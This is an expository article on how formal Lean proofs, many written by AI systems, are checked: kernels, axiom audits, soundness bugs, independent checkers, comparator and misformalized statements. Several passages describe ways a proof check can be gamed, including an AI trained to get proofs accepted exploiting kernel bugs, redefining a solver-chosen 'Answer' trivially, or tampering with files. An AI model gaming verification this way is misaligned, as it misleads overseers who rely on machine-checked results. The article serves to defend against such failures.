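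The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked this question about every ordered pair of different laws, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team answered all of them with a combination of human and automated proofs, and that Lean checked every answer. The paper has 34 authors.

For each pair of laws, a contributor had to either prove that the first implies the second or find a magma that obeys the first and breaks the second. For example, averaging two numbers gives the same result in either order, but averaging three numbers two at a time depends on which pair is averaged first, so the law x · y = y · x does not imply (x · y) · z = x · (y · z). One answer can settle other questions, because if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C.

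The 22 million statements were also unusually easy to check because they all have the same form. Anyone who has checked the list of laws, the definition of a magma and the meaning of "implies" has in effect checked them all. Contributors needed no overview because there was no larger argument to understand. The project is strong evidence that people and programs can share a huge number of separate tasks, but much weaker evidence about supervising one long argument.

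### Buzzard's plan for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state, but its proof depends on several thousand pages of mathematics. When Buzzard applied for a grant in 2023, typical formalization projects covered at most a few hundred pages. He therefore proposed to formalize, by 2029, a reduction of the theorem to results known in the 1980s. The plan covers roughly the work of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor in the 1990s, about 150 pages, but not the works it cites. It follows a more modern proof based on ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger.

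Buzzard has had to decide which results to assume and which to prove. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* lists several assumed results, including Barry Mazur's theorem about elliptic curves, which every known proof of Fermat's theorem needs.

*What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard 2026) describes a blueprint that starts with Fermat's theorem and works backwards. Its first chapter reduces the theorem to two simpler statements, a theorem of Wiles that the team intends to prove and Mazur's theorem, which it intends to assume. Both have blue nodes, so the colours don't show which one the team plans to prove. The software also could not connect one chapter's graph to the next, though Buzzard wanted readers to be able to open a node and see the proof beneath it.

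The division of labour that worked for PFR was harder to arrange for FLT. In May 2025 Buzzard said he needed to write more LaTeX, state more `sorry`s and set more tasks, because this brought in other people. That December, in the same discussion, *accelerating FLT (with tactics or AI)* (Buzzard 2025), he said most of the holes were still big theorems. When he broke one into other big theorems, he usually needed a few small lemmas to connect them, and people often proved those quickly. The assumed material, which nobody was working on, held up a full proof. By April 2026 he expected that contributors to the next stage would probably need to be at least PhD students in number theory.

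Definitions were another obstacle. Buzzard asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, which his proof needs. The first attempt was wrong, the second was less wrong and the third was nearly right. By then, he thought writing the definition himself would have been easier.

The informal mathematics contained mistakes too. In the summary of his talk *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard 2025), Buzzard mentions old mathematics in which the project had "poked holes". The Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes a more recent case, in which he had two AI models write an exposition, based on classic papers, of a theory he needed for the proof. Buzzard, an expert in the area, read it and missed a false claim about a standard construction. Another company's formalization tool then produced an explicit counterexample, and he corrected the text.

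Anthropic's AI agents have since formalized a complete proof of the theorem by an older route. Buzzard's project also aims to train people and add well-designed definitions to Mathlib. He had said that badly written proofs could set the project back because the team would have to maintain them for years.

### Who still needed to understand the whole proof

Contributors could prove lemmas, fill in background material and tidy code without an overview of the argument, but the people who divided it up and chose its definitions needed one. Massot thought formalization was usually limited by vague mathematical understanding, even though all Lean users lose time to technical problems. He thought a detailed blueprint speeds up a project mainly by communicating a clear understanding of the mathematics.

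PFR was small enough for Tao to write most of the blueprint before most of the Lean code. Tao (2023) expected that a larger project would need a significant group of people to develop the blueprint in parallel with the code. Utensil Song, who adapted leanblueprint to the current version of Lean, thought that one mathematician could almost manage the blueprint alone for PFR but not for Fermat's Last Theorem.

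Under Buzzard's plan, checking the Lean statement of each assumed theorem against the published result also takes expert knowledge, because a small change in a technical condition can make a true theorem false.

The projects with long arguments all had access to someone with an overview of the proof. Tao had helped to write the PFR proof, and the mathematicians who proved the new Carleson theorem wrote its blueprint themselves. Scholze worked with the Liquid Tensor team, according to Commelin's slides (Topos Institute, 2022). Buzzard was a student of Taylor and had worked in the field since the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was announced. These projects therefore show that most of a team can work without an overview, but not whether a team can work when nobody has one. People who receive a long proof and its blueprint from an AI system stronger than they are would be closer to the second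 situation.

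## How the computer checks the proofs

When Lean compiles a proof without errors, its kernel has accepted the proof. But the proof may still depend on a lemma that nobody has proved, the theorem stated in Lean may differ from the one in the paper, and the kernel itself may have a bug. Lean's developers have built checks for each of these problems, and in November 2026 mathematicians used them to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day.

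### What the kernel receives

Lean's logic is a kind of type theory. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, traces type theory to a paradox that Bertrand Russell found in 1901. Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. In type theory every expression has a type, and an expression that would create such a set is a syntax error.

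Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression of that type. This theorem says that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Here `h` is a proof of "p and q". The expression `h.right` extracts the proof of q, `h.left` extracts the proof of p, and `And.intro` joins them. The kernel works out the type of the whole second line, gets q ∧ p, and compares it with the statement in the first line. If `h.left` and `h.right` were swapped, the kernel would get p ∧ q and reject the proof.

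Procedures such as `omega` and `simp` usually write these expressions, and the kernel checks the result. The kernel also checks definitions, including inductive ones, which build objects step by step. The numbers in the blueprint about addition are defined this way. A proof assistant is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement, and a soundness bug is a mistake that lets it accept such a proof.

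Mathematicians used to set theory may wonder whether a theorem in type theory means the same thing. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to encode standard set theory in a type theory of the kind Lean uses. Werner also encoded a version of that type theory in set theory extended with axioms about very large sets.

### Axioms and hidden placeholders

A Lean proof can rest on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

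- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if a construction treats certain objects as equivalent, as fractions treat 1/2 and 2/4, those objects become equal in the result.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick a member of any non-empty type, even without a rule for choosing it. Lean's library uses this to prove that every statement is either true or false.

The command `#print axioms` can detect a missing proof because Lean converts every `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. In the blueprint about addition, the theorem `plus_comm` uses the unproved lemma `succ_plus`. Lean's editor still displays its double check mark beside `plus_comm`, because the mark doesn't depend on whether earlier lemmas are proved. But `#print axioms plus_comm` lists `sorryAx`.

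Such an audit does not detect assumptions in a theorem's statement. It reports no `sorryAx` for the conditional version, `plus_comm_if`, so a person has to read the statement to notice that the theorem assumes the lemma.

In a partial formalization, declaring each unproved lemma as an axiom with its own name can make the audit more useful, because the audit lists named axioms one by one. An overseer then knows exactly which statements to judge. However, Lean prints no warning about a declared axiom, so a reader who skips the audit may not realize that anything is missing.

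In older versions of Lean, the list may also include `Lean.trustCompiler`, which means that the proof relies on a calculation by compiled code that the kernel did not repeat. Checkers outside Lean cannot verify such a proof because they do not have Lean's compiler.

### Buzzard's four questions

Papers increasingly come with the assurance that their proofs have been "checked in Lean". On Xena, Buzzard listed four questions to answer before relying on this, especially if an AI system wrote the code:

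- Does the Lean statement match the statement in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove exactly that Lean statement?
- Is the proof valid?

People have to judge whether a Lean statement matches the paper, which can be hard even for experts. Computers can do nearly all the work of answering the other questions. Compiling the code doesn't settle the last two, because code can change what a familiar-looking statement means and a bug could lead Lean to accept an invalid proof. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the papers in OpenAI's October release, though he had no reason to expect that any of the answers would be no.

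Compilation alone can be difficult for large projects. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled the proof there.

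### Why AI-written code needs more care

Lean is also a programming language, and a project can include its own programs for constructing proofs. Compiling the project runs those programs, which can do anything the user's account allows. In theory, AI-generated code could delete all of Buzzard's files, so he put Anthropic's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

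The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from possibly malicious ones. An honest author may make mistakes but is trying to write a valid proof. For code from a trusted colleague, the editor's check marks and an axiom audit are usually enough. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends much stricter checks for them. Even without any intent to deceive, an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find an easier way to do so than proving the theorem.

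There is little sign so far that this happens in Lean. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls the concern theoretical, though he thinks the bugs themselves needed an urgent response.

In 2026 people using AI models found soundness bugs in both Lean and Rocq. Patrick Hulin found one of the Lean bugs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on July 22. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that relied on another bug.

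The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written by the programmer Chris Bailey.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of `False`, a statement that can never be true and from which any other statement follows. The developers had a fix an hour after the report. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the bug as a programming mistake in the kernel, not a flaw in Lean's logic. An ordinary attempt at a proof could not have triggered it.

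Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found more bugs by searching the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the August 10 release, lists fixes for five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz code. Only two of the five would have affected people who followed the manual's advice for checking untrusted proofs, and neither would have if those people also ran a second checker.

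Some people suggested restricting the programs that Lean projects may contain. De Moura rejected this because the kernel must refuse a bad proof whatever the rest of Lean does, and an attacker could bypass the rest of Lean anyway.

### Exporting the proof to other checkers

Lean stores compiled proofs in files, and a tool called `leanchecker` can pass them through the kernel again. This catches proofs that got into the files without a proper check. But earlier versions assumed that the files were well formed, so a skilled attacker could have tampered with them undetected.

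Exporting the proof with `lean4export` gives more protection. The program writes every definition, statement and proof to a plain data file. Reading the file does not run any of the author's code, so a checker can examine the proof in an environment where that code has never run. An overseer does not need to know who made the file, because if a sound checker accepts it and the statement is the intended one, the theorem is proved.

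The same file can go to several checkers. Nanoda is written in Rust and the official kernel in C++, so the two are unlikely to share a programming mistake. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, written in Lean, follows the official kernel closely, which made it vulnerable to the Collatz bug too. By December 2026, according to Breitner, 36 checkers had entered the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers. Its downloadable test suite has 140 proofs that a checker should accept and 97 that it should reject.

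Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which one caught a soundness error that the original kernel had missed. He compares storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare does not work either.

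De Moura gave part of an answer two days later. Nanoda caught all the further mistakes that Selsam's search had found. The version that accepted the Collatz code was also out of date. Bailey's project had fixed an unrelated bug in Nanoda a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the code. These cases show that a second checker can catch errors, although people found most of the errors by looking for bugs rather than because someone was relying on a false theorem.

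Paulson also objects to the size of Lean's kernel. It has built-in rules for inductive definitions, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. In Isabelle and HOL Light, programmers derive such definitions outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake there cannot make a false theorem provable. Paulson says this work is "like breaking rocks", and he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Breitner thinks the worries about Lean's underlying theory were exaggerated, but agrees that complicated bookkeeping in the code for inductive definitions made programming mistakes more likely.

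### Testing that the theorem is the one asked for

A checker can confirm that a proof is valid even if it proves the wrong theorem. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, wrote a program called comparator to check that a proof proves the right theorem. Comparator was first used in a series of AI mathematics competitions.

Reservoir's *Comparator* describes how it works. A person whom the user trusts writes a challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. The AI system, or whoever claims to have proved it, supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator compiles both files in sandboxes, exports them and checks three things:

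- The statement, and every definition it uses, is the same in both files.
- The proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
- The kernel accepts the exported proof. Users can add nanoda as a second checker.

Comparing the definitions matters because two theorems can look identical but differ in meaning if one file redefines a term. Comparator cannot detect errors in the challenge file. It also depends on the sandbox, and on nobody having compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge.

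Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and these are easy to game. For example, a challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to `Answer`, which the solver must define. The intended choices are "true" and "false", but a solver can instead define `Answer` as the Riemann hypothesis and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator will accept this, so its documentation says that someone or something else must always check such solutions.

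### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

Running several checkers makes it less likely that a bug goes unnoticed. A proof that a checker never accepts a false theorem would rule out programming mistakes in its checking algorithm. Carneiro has worked for years on such a proof for lean4lean, but it did not yet cover inductive definitions when the Collatz bug appeared.

Breitner tried a different approach during parental leave. On July 30 he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system modelled on set theory. These justifications would establish that each particular proof the checker accepted was correct, but not that the checker was always correct. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical and he abandoned it.

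He then turned to con-leche, a checker written in Lean with a general proof of correctness. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under his close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof guarantees a model in set theory for whatever con-leche accepts, which means that every accepted definition and theorem can be interpreted as a true statement about sets. `False` has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it if set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, or parallel streams of computation.

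Some trust is still necessary. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a bug in that kernel could have made it accept a faulty proof. The risk is small, since the proof would have had to trigger the bug, and people can check it with other kernels too. The Lean compiler, which turns con-leche into an executable program, could also contain mistakes. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler, which is very unlikely to contain the same mistake.

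Since version 4.35.0, Lean has come with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all four and the official kernel on a project.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. Its 17 million lines filled 175,187 modules, or separate Lean files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks that he ran at MIT that day with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By 22:05 UTC they stood as follows:

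| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation of all modules | No errors | 16:43 |
| Lean's kernel on the compiled modules | Accepted all | About 18:17 |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| con-leche's comparison of the statements | All five theorems matched | 21:19 |
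| lean4lean on the compiled modules | Accepted all | About 21:55 |
| Lean's kernel on the exported proof | No verdict yet | Still running |
| comparator | Statements and axioms passed in one run | Still running |

The five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four related results, including its counterpart for a family of similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The audit found only the three standard axioms for each theorem. The challenge file uses Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Under that definition, every input where the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes the input 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean has to assign one.

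Because the definition came from Mathlib, somebody could have undermined the check by altering the machine's copy of Mathlib. Sutherland compared all 8,322 compiled files in that copy with the official versions and found them identical byte for byte. The challenge export also matched one that another group had published.

Some of the checkers had trouble with the proof's size and complexity. Lean4lean reached its default step limit in five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, though a newer version of con-leche did support it. The official kernel was slow because it uses a single thread.

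Anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the check without compiling the code. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and running comparator on it needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. Con-leche needs about half as much memory and takes less than four minutes on 64 threads.

On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Their joint statement on the Lean community blog answered each of Buzzard's questions:

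- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code, and they had all obtained the same export file.
- Comparator and con-leche had both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the exported proof.

This case was unusually easy to oversee because the statement was short and Mathlib already contained everything needed to express it. Nobody had to understand any of the 17 million lines, and the communities said they looked forward to work explaining the new ideas in them.

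Larger proofs may be harder to check. A formal proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem already has more than 50 million lines, and some members of the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura wrote in October that the current way of using external checkers would not scale to projects of that size. The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on checkers that can process a project in stages.

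## How people check that the formal statement is the right one

Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines of Lean:

```
def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

It fails because ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0. Two more conditions repair the statement:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
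```

No condition on c is needed, since two positive powers never add up to 0. Lean compiles both versions, and the kernel cannot check which one matches Fermat's claim. A mathematician who knows some Lean can tell within seconds, but this gets much harder when a statement uses thousands of lines of new definitions.

Buzzard wrote on Xena that, of the roughly 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that never states the paper's main result. One of them presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated the main result, and anyone who compares the code with the paper can see that it doesn't, but most mistakes are harder to spot.

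### Kinds of wrong statement

People tend to discover a mistake that makes a statement false because nobody can prove the statement, but until then it looks like a hard problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, gave two AI provers 20 statements with proven defects, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three of them and the other solved two. A mistake can also leave a statement true but different from the intended one, as in the lemma for Erdős problem 392, and provers can then prove it easily.

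Many mistakes involve a missing condition. For example, √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 for real numbers a and b that are at least 0, but without that condition, a = b = −1 gives the false statement 1 ≤ −1. Some omissions are harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize the Lean version of a textbook exercise for leaving out the condition that a vector space has finite dimension, which they say the theorem needs. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions, because the axiom of choice implies that every subspace has a complement, so the Lean statement is a true and more general theorem.

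Conditions can also contradict each other. Nothing then satisfies them, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning that it is true whatever its conclusion. In one problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined, N was meant to be the smallest period of a sequence, and the Lean version required that no smaller natural number be a period. But 0 is a smaller natural number, and every sequence trivially repeats with period 0, so no N could meet the condition.

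Even short definitions can be wrong at edge cases. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, which Google DeepMind and others maintain. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. Lean also gives a polynomial a coefficient of 0 for every power above its highest, and 0 is even, so no polynomial qualified. Another definition required the growth of a group to stay below a polynomial bound C·nᵈ for every n. At n = 0 the bound is 0 unless d = 0, but the growth function already counts one element, so no infinite group could qualify.

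Default values are a related hazard. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so 2/0 is 0, √−1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately exploited this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a condition on a subtraction that cannot go below 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 upwards, because differences such as 6 − 20 count as 0. The proof used ordinary arithmetic and no extra axioms, and it passed all six kernel checks.

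The hardest mistakes to see are definitions with the right name and the wrong content. Erdős problem 274 asks about covering a group with non-overlapping pieces. The first Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* used Mathlib's `Partition`, which for subgroups requires only that the pieces generate the whole group, not that together they contain every element. *Formal Conjectures* also records a version of Erdős problem 944, which asks whether certain graphs exist. That version required such a graph on every set of vertices, however small. *CriticLean* (2025) lists cases in which a formalization replaced locally uniform convergence with pointwise convergence, a weaker notion with a similar name. Such errors may not appear in the main theorem, and *FormalRx* (2026) gives defects in helper definitions their own category.

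The contributors to Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 wrong statements, which they sort by cause:

| Cause | Corrected statements |
|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source, for example by dropping a condition or confusing "for all" with "there exists" | 140 |
| Overlooking how Lean handles numbers, types or operations | 103 |
| Missing a convention that the source took for granted | 23 |
| Copying a mistake that had crept into the literature | 15 |
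| Slips of syntax, such as misplaced brackets | 9 |
| A mathematical error in the source | 1 |

In the first, second and fifth rows, which make up 87% of the total, the source was accurate and explicit, so a careful reader could have found the error by comparing the source with the Lean code. The other 39 cases required knowledge of the field. For example, a question by the mathematician Ben Green about sums of two sets of numbers tacitly concerns only sufficiently large numbers, but the first Lean version covered all numbers. The table counts only mistakes that somebody found.

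### The definitions beneath a headline theorem

To judge a statement, a reader has to know what every term in it means. That involves following each definition down to the definitions it uses, until everything left is something that other people have already vetted. The length of the proof makes no difference, as three famous problems show:

| Problem | Lean proof | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|---|
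| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | A short definition that experts have vetted in Mathlib |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | None | Over 10,000 lines of definitions |

Stating the Riemann hypothesis formally requires little beyond the zeta function, which is in Mathlib. Buzzard (2021) wrote that the hypothesis could already be stated in a proof assistant, five years before there was a proof to check.

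The Hodge conjecture is about which topological features of spaces defined by polynomial equations come from smaller spaces of the same kind. When Buzzard (2019), in *The Hodge Conjecture*, asked how far Lean was from being able to state it, Sébastien Gouëzel replied "Quite far". Lean lacked much of what was needed, including cohomology, the standard tool for describing such features. Buzzard reported that in November 2026 a proposed formalization relied on more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture, and that Mathlib still lacked several of the definitions, including the map that assigns a topological feature to each smaller space.

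The classification of finite simple groups lies in between. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the complete list has eighteen infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. One family contains the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, another contains the alternating groups on five or more symbols, and the other sixteen contain groups "of Lie type". Axiom's agents wrote the 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formalization contains 2.05 million declarations.

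Buzzard looked at how much code a reader would need to read to understand the theorem. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines in more than 900 files, but only the roughly 5,600 lines containing the definitions matter, about one for every 7,700 lines of the proof. That is still a lot to read. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, so their definitions come from Tau Ceti, a library in which AI systems write all the code while people direct and review the plans. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked these definitions.

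*Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean as a list of possibilities joined by "or". The statement looks short because all the difficulty is in the definitions. To avoid writing proofs inside those definitions, the project used an axiom called `omitted`, which proves anything. This is harmless in a file meant only for reading, but a file that relies on it can't certify a proof.

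A definition can also be short and still unhelpful. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Mario Carneiro complained about attempts to define a sporadic group as "the group which is simple and has order" (number of elements) equal to some large number. A reader can check that definition at a glance, but it gives no way to build the group, and it works only if exactly one simple group has that order. Some orthogonal and symplectic groups, from two different families of finite simple groups, have equal orders. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) had to tell them apart by counting the types of elements that have no effect when applied twice.

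People choosing problems for AI systems can avoid much of this reading by picking ones that mostly need existing Mathlib definitions. The organizers of Lean's leaderboard for formalization ask for such problems, with perhaps a page of extra setup. Research in a new area usually needs more setup than that.

### Writing the statement down first

One safeguard is to put the formal statement in its own file, like the challenge file that comparator uses, and have people review it. Ideally, someone other than the prover writes the file before the proof exists.

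The Formal Conjectures repository has 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems, and has already served this purpose for several major results. In 2026 mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps and a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. Formal proofs of statements already in the repository confirmed both. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time also used the repository's statement, with changes only to details such as imports and notation.

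A file of formal statements written in advance prevents anyone from changing the statements to fit the proof. It doesn't prevent mistakes in the file, and people can only write one for statements they have already thought of. If an AI system invents a new definition during a proof, and the main theorem or an unproved lemma depends on it, there will be no reviewed version to compare it with.

### Tests and known examples

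Programmers test a function by running it on inputs for which they know the answer, and formalizers can do the same with definitions. Suppose that somebody had defined addition in the small blueprint like this:

```
def plus (m n : Num) : Num := .zero
```

Every sum is now zero. The headline theorem, m + n = n + m, is still true and even easier to prove. A test exposes the mistake at once:

```
example : plus (.succ .zero) (.succ .zero)
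    = .succ (.succ .zero) := rfl
```

The keyword `example` states a theorem without naming it, and `rfl` makes Lean calculate both sides and compare them. The test passes under the correct definition, where 1 + 1 comes out as 2, and fails under the wrong one. The Liquid Tensor team's folder of examples tested much harder definitions in the same way.

Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 test statements and 608 statements that develop the basic properties of new definitions. Together they make up 36% of the repository, and about 98% of them have proofs. The faulty definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients would have failed almost any positive test, such as the claim that x + 1 has odd coefficients.

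For larger objects, known theorems can serve as test cases. Höhn's atlas constructs groups in Lean, including 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, and proves their orders and simplicity. A mistake in a construction would very probably produce a group of the wrong size or one that is not simple.

Tests catch errors only in the cases somebody thinks to test. Karazoupis's false Goldbach statement gives the right answer for 6, since 3 + 3 = 6, but the wrong one for 8. Calculating its condition for 20 revealed the problem. An audit of all 999,998 even numbers from 6 to two million then showed that the pair (3, 3) was a false solution for every one except 6. A much stronger check is to prove properties that only the intended object can have. Addition is the only operation that satisfies both m + 0 = m and m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1, so someone who has proved these two rules about `plus` no longer needs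 to read its definition. Few research-level definitions can be characterized by such a short list of rules.

### Searching for counterexamples

A prover can also help check a formal statement. If it proves the negation, the statement is false, and if it proves the statement far too easily, something is probably wrong with the statement. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and people who inspect the results find mainly misformalizations.

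Simpler programs can search much larger collections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers that look for risky patterns and try to rule out the risk. When a checker finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the denominator is never zero, and it reports the statement if it fails. Other checkers search for counterexamples and contradictory conditions. The researchers ran the checkers on 13 versions of five widely used problem collections, about 10,000 statements with many duplicates, and got 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 had machine-checked evidence of a defect. Most of the rest were warnings, including 1,518 possible divisions by zero, and many warnings are false alarms.

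Such a search cannot find a true statement that differs from the intended one, unless its proof is suspiciously easy. The AI system Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124 from Formal Conjectures, and accounts differ on what was wrong with that version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it was weaker than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement had an unintended extra hypothesis that Aristotle's proof did not need. Both accounts could be true, since the statement may still be too weak without the extra hypothesis.

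The prover's failure to prove or disprove a formal statement is also weak evidence that the statement is the right one, because a slightly wrong statement of a hard open problem will resist both, just as a correct one will.

### Comparing independent versions

Two people can formalize the same concept separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. The kernel checks this proof, so nobody has to read it. If only one of them made a mistake, the two versions would normally not be equivalent.

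On paper, mathematicians switch freely between equivalent definitions, but in Lean each switch needs a proof. When researchers first added an exercise about perfect sets to the ProofNet collection, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, so they wrote out a condition with the same meaning. A later version of the collection used Mathlib's new definition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that nobody can replace one with the other in Lean without proving that they are equivalent. Such a proof would also have checked the two versions against each other.

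Höhn builds groups from codes, lattices, algebras and finite geometries, and proves several classical theorems relating the resulting models. Agreement between such different constructions is good evidence because unrelated mistakes are unlikely to produce the same group.

The method fails if both versions share a mistake. In ProverBench, one of the five collections, a problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in terms of u = y − 2x, but the source swaps x and u in its formula. Careful translations would agree with one another and still be false. Two versions by the same AI model, or by two models trained on the same texts, may also share mistakes. How often this happens matters to anyone hoping to replace human readers with several AI formalizers.

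### Expert review

Somebody has to read the formal statement and decide what it means. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, think learning to read Lean is much quicker than learning to write it. To practise, their group asked a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one faithful and one with a subtle error, and tried to spot the error. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI had formalized his own papers correctly. Checking is easier for an author who knows the mathematics well than for an overseer who doesn't, so his experience doesn't show how accurately people judge statements in general.

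Experts can notice a convention that the source never mentions, or a concept that is not quite the right one. They can also improve the source. Several attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 showed that the published question needed more conditions, and the problem's official wording now includes them.

Expert reviewers don't catch every incorrect formal statement. People with Lean experience and knowledge of the subject review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, and Mathlib maintainers and other specialists audited the first set of problems before its release. A later audit of 100 statements sampled from the repository still found at least 14 that did not match their sources.

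Review also takes a lot of work, and one round is not always enough. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes joining two repositories, one on the classification of finite simple groups and one on vertex operator algebras, to formalize a theorem connecting the Monster, the largest sporadic group, with functions from number theory. Doubts arose repeatedly about whether the formal statements expressed the expected mathematics and would still do so as the repositories changed. Guu calls what builds up when people reuse unchecked definitions "semantic debt". The code still compiles, but its users lose track of which results they can rely on.

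In a 2024 discussion of how to define the sporadic groups, Commelin wrote that even if AI did the proofs, "we still want to do the statement by hand". Tau Ceti has since become an early test of what happens when people leave the definitions to AI as well.

### A finished proof as evidence for its statement

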